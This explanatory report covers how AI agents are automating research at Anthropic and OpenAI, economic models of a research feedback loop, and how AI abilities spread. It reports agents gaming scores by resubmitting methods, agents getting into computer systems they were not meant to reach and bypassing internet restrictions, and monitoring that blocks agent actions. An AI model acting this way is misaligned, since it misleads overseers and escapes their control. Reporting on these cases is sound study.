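Safety testing is much slower. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. It did not announce a firm conclusion until 1 September. Meanwhile, its researchers could still use Astra, but only in more secure research environments, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring outside evaluation before a company uses such a model internally, which would delay research with the model until the tests were finished.

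### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

Loading a model quickly is of little use if staff can't trust it with much work. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models now handle. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company built this estimate, called the R&D Automation Index, from internal work records, including Slack messages. Claude models rated the work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

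Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. Chan and colleagues date the February figure to March, which would make the rise faster. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above in August, and none was at level 5.

One weakness of the index is that Anthropic's own models did the rating. If the same rater scored both months in the same way, a consistent bias in Claude's favour would distort the level of the index more than its rise. The index also measures who did the work rather than how much it contributed, and a routine bug fix may contribute much less to the next model than one good idea.

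Work records are probably still better evidence than staff surveys. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey about AI research. METR criticised the survey's sample size and question framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Outsiders may soon be able to check the newer figures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its employees'.

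Anthropic disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. That is about three times Epoch AI's estimate of the number of people working at all the frontier laboratories combined. Many of the agents may have been small helpers that other agents started, so it is hard to tell from this count how many researchers they could replace.

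OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's use of agents grew quickly. Before June 2026, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for about 25 hours, or 3.1 eight-hour workdays, for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. The total also includes time that agents spend on mistakes.

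OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The classifier left out tasks whose outcome it could not determine, which may well include the most open-ended research.

Researchers use agents most for the practical parts of research. In January, OpenAI's researchers used them mainly to write code for research and infrastructure. By August they also used them heavily for technical help and for monitoring experiments. One internal team stopped holding office hours for technical problems because so few researchers came. High-level planning was still a very small share of what the agents wrote.

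Anthropic found a similar division of labour in sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and which approach to take, but 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

### Open-ended questions

Independent researchers have tested agents that must also do the planning. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how a model for tables of data can detect that new data differs from what it has seen.

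An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of two questions for six days, with $3,000 for inference, further credit for experiments and full web access. The human authors graded the two resulting papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People helped only with logistics, such as supplying credentials and patching a bug in the software that connected the model to its tools. Most of the project's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

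The failures were in judgment. In the study of personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents rejected their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small datasets, then presented the negative results as findings. AI reviewers read their drafts and pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents needed to start again with a better design, but they added caveats instead. Both finished with more than half of their inference budget unspent.

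Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better. But for research of this kind, a laboratory running 30,000 of the agents tested would mostly get papers that its staff had to reject.

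### Problems with a score

Agents do much better when a computer can score their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test 15 months later.

Chen and colleagues tried this approach on alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and agreeing with users to flatter them, and tackled them one at a time. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research and proposed ways to train the behaviour out of a small model. Another copy of Opus checked each agent's code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip,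 and separate software scored the result. The agents shared their findings on a forum and kept going for up to 48 hours.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten behaviours, including on tests the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method for a single behaviour, together covering seven of the ten. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. Five agents cost about $130 in inference over that time, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

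The comparison is biased in the agents' favour. They could learn from each result, while the people submitted an idea and could not revise it. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

In a fairer test, 30 runs in which agents began from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which agents chose their own. For problems like these, a laboratory may not need to wait for its staff to suggest a direction, though people still have to choose the problem and build the tests.

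Agents might also shorten the time needed to prepare a new model. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. With the best set, the early version scored 65 per cent on a safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only ten behaviours, so agents had not replaced the whole process.

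Scores can also be misleading. Of the 1,601 methods in the main experiments, 39 involved cheating, usually by an agent that resubmitted the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. Monitoring caught those cases, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of errors that neither people nor agents notice. Much alignment research has no clear test of success, so a laboratory could collect convincing results and wrongly conclude that its next model was safe. Faster agents would make this problem worse if the laboratory became more confident because it had more results.

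### Chips and reviewers

OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of what agents cost a laboratory that also needs its chips for experiments and customers. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. The average was therefore at least $940 a day. At 25 agent-hours a day, that is at least about $38 an hour, assuming that both figures cover the same people and days.

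At that rate, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would cost $27 million a day, or $6.5 million at the $9 an hour worked out earlier for Claude Opus 4.7. Josh You estimates Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter at about $109 million a day, so the agents would account for 6 to 25 per cent of it. The true share is probably lower, since public prices include a profit margin. Even so, a tenfold increase in agents could use most of the company's chips, and the experiments those agents launch need chips as well.

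The agents can free up some capacity themselves. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped OpenAI improve its serving software and cut the cost of serving its models by 20 per cent. If all the saving is chip time, the same chips can now do 25 per cent more work.

Human attention is harder to expand than the number of agents. Suppose a researcher's agents take two hours per task, and the researcher takes half an hour to check each result. Twenty-five agent-hours a day produce about 12 results, which take about six hours to check. With ten times as many agents, checking would take about 60 hours a day. Laboratories could hire more reviewers, but that takes far longer than starting more agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint inside Anthropic.

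For open-ended research, checking an agent's work can cost more than running the agent. Each agent in the NeurIPS test used less than $1,500 of inference. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading this thoroughly takes experts days. At $150 an hour, two eight-hour days of an expert's time would cost $2,400.

Anthropic has automated much of the checking for dangerous behaviour. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that a monitor examines every action by agents on the internal platform before they carry it out, usually within seconds. Of the more than one billion agent decisions from August that Anthropic analysed, the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. But these systems look for unsafe actions, so they can miss an agent that follows every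 rule but draws the wrong conclusion from an experiment.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies suspended some of this work in 2026 after agents got into computer systems they were not supposed to reach. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

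In September, OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Agents depend on tools, so the pause also applied to automated researchers running on those models.

Some people inside AI companies want to go more slowly. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

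Restricting one model may do little to slow a laboratory's research as a whole. In the week after OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning with models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. By these figures, Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and total use fell by only about 2 per cent.

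## Does research speed up in proportion to the number of researchers?

Research probably speeds up less than proportionally. In the standard economic model, 100 times as many researchers might make a field advance 10 to 30 times as fast, and the gain fades as the remaining ideas get harder to find. Automated researchers could offset this in a way that people can't, because some of their discoveries let the same chips run more copies of them. Whether that would keep AI progress accelerating depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured well.

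### The standard model

Tadepalli starts from a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

*A* is the level of technology. For AI, it can stand for how much useful work software gets from a given amount of computation. *R* is research effort, which we can think of as the number of researchers, and *δ* is a constant.

The exponent *λ* measures how much of the extra effort is useful. If *λ* were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress. Economists usually assume it is lower because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The table shows how much faster progress becomes at two values of *λ*.

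| Researchers | Speed if *λ* = 0.5 | Speed if *λ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 3 times | 6 times |
| 100 times as many | 10 times | 32 times |
| 10,000 times as many | 100 times | 1,000 times |

The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves by the time the technology is four times as good. Researchers in AI have already found some of the easy ideas, such as removing duplicate pages from training text, and those can't be discovered again. A field therefore needs more and more researchers to keep the same growth rate.

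### When copies find ways to run more copies

Suppose a laboratory's chips run 100,000 automated researchers, who discover how to generate each token with half the computation. The same chips can now run 200,000. If *λ* is 0.75, doubling the researchers would by itself make progress 68 per cent faster. But *A* has doubled too, which makes the next idea harder to find. With both effects included, progress is 19 per cent faster than before if *β* is 0.5, and 16 per cent slower if *β* is 1.

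Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*λ* − *β*), so the loop accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* is *λ* divided by *β*. The condition applies once AI does all the research, and it assumes that the number of effective researchers rises in proportion to *A*.

Researchers can estimate *r* without knowing *λ* or *β* separately. When technology and research effort both grow steadily, *r* equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. Tadepalli's main estimate of *r* is 1.07, based on AI software becoming about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The table compares this with the earlier estimates he collected from Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill.

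| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

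Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The data also have biases in both directions. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies were adding chips rapidly in the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from chips, which would make the true *r* lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pre-training, and counting them would make *r* higher.

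Chan and colleagues estimate how fast the loop could run by averaging Ho and Whitfill's results across three fields, which gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. At those values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

But a *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research, which is hard to believe if they duplicate any of one another's work. With the same *r* but a *λ* of 0.75, the tenfold acceleration would take about 30 months, and with a *λ* of 0.5 it would take about 44. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in speed when a laboratory first adds millions of AI copies to a few thousand staff.

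The acceleration also can't last forever, because at some point computers reach physical limits and *r* falls below 1. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which requires chips. If a laboratory had 100 times as many researchers but the same number of chips, many of the researchers might have to wait for their experiments to run.

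How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose researchers and chips for experiments start out equally important, and measure each relative to today's amount. A common formula for the research effort they produce together is

*R* = [½ × researchers^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + ½ × chips^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

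The next table applies it to a laboratory whose supply of chips stays fixed.

| Elasticity (*σ*) | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is below 1, the supply of chips limits how fast research can go, however many researchers there are. If it is above 1, clever researchers can largely make up for having few chips, for example by designing experiments that need less computation.

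Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity for AI companies from changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips. According to Tadepalli, their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

A crucial unknown is whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Suppose a laboratory's test models always need 1 per cent of the computation used to train its largest model. When the largest training run becomes ten times bigger, each test also needs ten times the computation, so the same chips can run only a tenth as many. More efficient algorithms don't solve this by themselves, because they reduce the computation needed for the tests and the largest run by the same proportion. Chan and colleagues conclude from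 the limited data that if experiments have to grow in this way, software improvements alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress happen in months or less.

The evidence is mixed. Small experiments can reveal a lot, as those behind Chinchilla did. But some methods, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains when training computation is high and relatively small ones when it is low. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a point set by the amount of training computation. In that case, if the supply of chips stopped growing, progress would eventually stop too, however many researchers the laboratory had.

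A laboratory could also use its copies to get more chips, since a better model brings in revenue that pays for hardware. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in one of their models, but expect it to be slower than the software loop because somebody has to build the chips and data centres.

Cunningham and colleagues also propose ways to measure the elasticity. An AI company could randomly give some teams extra researchers and others extra chips, then compare their progress. That would be expensive, and a cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the people, twice the chips, or both. If a manager expects almost no speedup from twice the people, the team is short of chips.

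A shortage of data can slow research in a similar way. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. A shortage may matter less in AI research than in fields such as biology, because agents can create their own data by changing a program, running it and seeing whether it works better.

### Tasks that only people can do

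A second objection is that AI may automate most research tasks but not all of them. Tadepalli divides research into many tasks and lets *α* be the share that AI can do. If the laboratory has *L* human researchers and unlimited AI labour, its total research effort cannot exceed

*L* / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

Here *σ* measures how easily more work on one task can replace work on another, and it has to be below 1.

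If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and *σ* is 0.5, the formula gives *L* / 0.1², so the laboratory can do as much research as if it had 100 times its human staff. At this value of *σ*, the tasks work like steps in a sequence, whose times add up to the total. Only a tenth of the steps still need people, and each of those has ten times as many people because nobody is working on the others, so the work is 100 times as fast.

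The limit depends heavily on both numbers. Tadepalli's own calculations use a *σ* of 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if *σ* = 0 | Limit if *σ* = 0.5 | Limit if *σ* = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times the staff | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | about 130,000 times |

With 90 per cent of tasks automated and *σ* at 0.5, getting close to the limit of 100 times the original effort takes a lot of AI labour. A laboratory whose chips supply 100 times as much labour as its staff reaches 55 times the original effort, and one whose chips supply 1,000 times as much reaches 93 times. Duplication reduces the benefit further. If *λ* is 0.5, progress is only 10 times as fast even at the limit.

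Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, reaches a stricter limit with Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a computer program runs on many processors. If people have to do 10 per cent of the work, the work goes at most 10 times as fast, even if agents do the rest instantly. Tadepalli's limit is higher because he assumes that the laboratory can move its people to the remaining tasks, and that ten people finish such a task ten times as fast as one. The second assumption is reasonable for reviewing a pile of experimental results, but much less so for choosing a research direction.

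The reply to this objection is that the share of automated tasks keeps rising. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. One doubling would take a laboratory from 90 to 96 per cent automation, and raise the limit at *σ* = 0.5 from 100 to 625 times the staff.

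In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if automation spreads fast enough and the cost of running automated researchers falls fast enough. He ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. In another 37 per cent, automation spread fast enough but the cost did not fall fast enough, and in 7 per cent the reverse happened. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges of values he chose. The simulations also ignore the computation needed for experiments, which could make the true chance lower.

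The estimate for automation may also be too optimistic. It assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon, but some short tasks are hard. For example, an experienced researcher may need very little time to decide which ideas to pursue, but the agents in the NeurIPS test failed at this.

### How many researchers can work at once

The standard model sets no upper limit on the speed of research. If *λ* is 0.5, a million times as many researchers always make progress 1,000 times as fast. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) finds this implausible. However many engineers a robot factory hires, they cannot double its productivity in the next ten minutes. They have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times, and each round has to wait for the one before.

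Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort a field can use at once. The limit depends on what he calls parallelisation technology. This covers the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results, such as software that lets agents work as a team. If a laboratory's tools can keep 50,000 copies usefully busy and it runs a million, the other 950,000 add nothing until the tools improve.

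He expects two things to limit the speedup in AI research. Many calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. Copies also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on what to do next.

If *r* is below 1, progress does not keep accelerating in Trammell's model either. If *r* is above 1, the outcome depends on how fast the limit rises.

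| How fast the limit rises | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | It accelerates as in the standard model |
| Faster than the technology itself, but slower than research effort | It still accelerates without end, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | It may become faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

Trammell thinks automating research will probably still lead to a technological explosion, but he objects that forecasts of when it will happen leave out a quantity that hardly anyone has studied.

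He also suggests that copies might work together better than people do, because new copies need no training period, can share code and experiment logs directly, and presumably won't leave to start a rival company. Copies of today's models think too much alike, which he considers a severe drawback, but developers might eventually train them to be more varied than any human team. Switching from people to copies could therefore produce a large one-time increase in the limit.

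Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, for the same length of time. Researchers could find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, then improve the coordination tools and measure how much that size changes. Keeping the time fixed helps separate the effect of crowding from the effect of the problem getting harder as the easy improvements run out. The existing experiments with small teams cannot show how crowding affects thousands of copies.

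The time it takes to build each new model sets another limit. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the delay between an improvement and the faster research it leads to. If each improvement leads to one 1.5 times as large in the next model, and a new model takes six months, improvements can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, even with unlimited researchers. If a new model takes three months, the limit is about fivefold. Laboratories can shorten the delay by repeatedly improving one model after pre-training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

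### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine that their company had 30 copies of each employee, as skilled as the original but thinking 30 times as fast. In this scenario, the copies ran on separate chips, and the supply of chips for training and experiments grew at its usual rate.

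The researchers estimated how long the company would take to make progress that would normally take a given number of years. The table converts their estimates into speeds.

| Researcher | Over 3 to 5 years' progress | Over 10 years' progress | Over 30 to 60 years' progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 2 to 2.5 times | 3 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | – | – |
| 3 | – | – | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 2.5 to 3.3 times | – |
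| 5 | 3 times | 5 to 10 times | – |

The company in this scenario has 900 times as much thinking as before, but Forethought sums up the researchers' answers as progress 2 to 20 times as fast. Duplication can't fully explain the gap, because one person thinking 30 times as fast duplicates nobody's work. If thinking were all that mattered, the extra speed alone would make progress 30 times as fast. Most of the researchers said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. In the standard model, 900 times the effort would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast if *λ* were between 0.1 and 0.44, where *λ* also reflects the shortage of chips.

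They disagreed about how much the copies could get around this. One thought that never having a bug would make experiments 5 per cent faster, while two others thought it would make them 2 to 5 times as fast. Estimates of the gain from dividing people and chips better between projects ranged from 5 per cent to 100-fold. One researcher worried that the copies would create work for each other, for instance by having to review each other's code, as engineers do in large companies.

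Five people are a very small sample, and Forethought found them through its own professional contacts. It thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The five also answered before AI agents could do much research, so they were predicting how such a company would work.

### Is progress already feeding on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues use more recent data to estimate whether AI already helps research enough to sustain an acceleration. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In past data, a one-point rise in the score went with about 15 per cent more training computation, and they assume that making algorithms 15 per cent more efficient would also raise the score by one point. They assume that *r* is 1, so 15 per cent more research effort makes algorithms 15 per cent more efficient.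 The loop can then sustain itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive, because that is enough to produce the next point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point. For a gain of 15 per cent per point, staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration.

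Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues believe newer models add more per point than older ones did.

The conclusion also depends on the value of *r*. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, each point would need to make research only about 8 per cent more productive, so the 9 per cent from Anthropic's survey would be enough. The evidence so far is therefore only slightly against a self-sustaining acceleration.

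Chan and colleagues take the possibility very seriously. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They accept that the gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close. They want governments to prepare now because there may be little time once an explosion starts. Forecasters were more doubtful in August 2025. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth of effective computation, which counts both extra chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. People with strong forecasting records gave a median of 8 per cent.

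Faster progress would not by itself prove that the feedback loop had taken hold. Burtsev points out that a company can speed up its research by spending more on chips and staff, without making the feedback stronger. AI could also cause a burst of progress that soon runs out. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and agents cut the cost of one to a hundredth. The total cost falls by just under half, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. Agents may well be best at this kind of work, which is easy to check.

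More data from AI companies would considerably reduce the uncertainty. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast AI becomes more efficient would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, more than knowing everything else in the model would. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. They found no public figures for spending on running agents. OpenAI has said only that the share of its research computation used for coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, which is impossible to interpret without knowing the initial share.

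## How fast do new abilities spread beyond the laboratory?

Customers can usually use a new AI ability within days of a model's release, but other developers need months to match it. Organisations may need years to change their work enough to benefit much, so faster AI research could take a long time to show up in the wider economy.

### Release

Customers usually use a leading model by sending text to servers that run it, so the developer can improve every copy at once by loading new parameters on those servers. If the new model is better at spotting risky clauses in contracts, every law firm that uses it gains that skill on the same day. New faults spread just as quickly, so careful firms test a new version on their own work before they switch.

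Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents ran on a model that no customer could use. High prices also keep the newest models out of routine work at first, although prices fall fastest soon after release.

Even a released model can serve only as many customers as its developer has chips for. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The three companies probably had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents between them. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million, of which about 16 million were running if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six.

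If these companies could take over every other AI chip, they could run three to five times as many copies. But those chips are already in use. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI chips and use many of them to choose what people see in their feeds. Other chips run open models, or systems for images, biology and robotics.

A developer can still outbid other users for computing capacity. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of a second one. Deals like this give a developer capacity much sooner than building a data centre would, but they don't add to the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI thinks demand from Anthropic and OpenAI is the most likely reason that chip rents rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026.

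This room for expansion may last only a few years. If Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20 per cent of the world's computation and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 per cent in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total does. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to quadruple their computation would then require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year. From $1 trillion in 2027, three doublings would take that spending to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7 per cent of the world's current economic output.

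### How soon others catch up

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its developer can't withdraw the model or control who uses it, so an ability becomes hard to contain once an open-weight model has it.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It measured the lag for each day by taking the open model with the highest score on its capabilities index and finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which was higher than GPT-5 from eight months earlier but lower than Gemini 3 Pro from five months earlier.

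Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of simulations. If it had simply required a higher score, the average lag would have been six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points. Cunningham and colleagues equate each point with 15 per cent more training computation, so this gap corresponds to about three times as much.

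Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gathers estimates for other abilities, most of them longer.

| Comparison | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Capabilities index, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Capabilities index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
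| Models that fit on one consumer graphics card, August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

The four-month figure is probably too low for real work. Developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily for public benchmarks, and the models do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, which would make it nearly eight months. That may be too high, because some of the private tests used open models hosted by outside companies, which may have run them badly.

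Useful work is a harder standard than a benchmark score. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim, surely exaggerating, that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the open model that caused a sensation in January 2025. But they consider the open models of summer 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

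In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers showed that GLM 5.3, an open model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Such attacks are possible because the corrected code can become public before users receive the update. The developer of a closed model can refuse to serve customers who want such attacks. If open models trail closed ones by six or seven months in cybersecurity, restricting access to a closed model gives defenders about that long to prepare. They would lose that time if somebody stole the closed model's weights.

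The largest open models still need a server with several expensive chips, and models small enough for a home computer take longer to reach the same level. According to a copy of Epoch AI's August 2025 analysis on the Longterm Wiki, a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models of up to about 40 billion parameters that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautions that the true lag may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks. One card also runs far fewer copies than a laboratory's data centre, so it can't provide a comparable automated workforce.

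### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the answers. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 21.8 per cent in late July 2026, and to 25 per cent by 1 November. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in about three more years.

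Older figures from the survey are not comparable with newer ones. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, then widened the question to any business function. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12 per cent answered yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30 per cent answered yes to the new one by February 2026. In October 2026, an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, but the results barely changed.

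Firms have predicted their own AI use quite well. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the turn of the year and that firms' plans implied 22 per cent within six months, close to the actual figure. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match for early 2025, when about 9 per cent of firms planned to use AI within six months and roughly that share did. Adoption may therefore depend more on how firms plan and budget than on when the latest model is released.

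Most firms are tiny, so the share of firms using AI understates how common it is at work. The 18 per cent of firms that use AI employ 32 per cent of workers. By October 2026, Willison's average for firms with at least 250 employees was 40.7 per cent.

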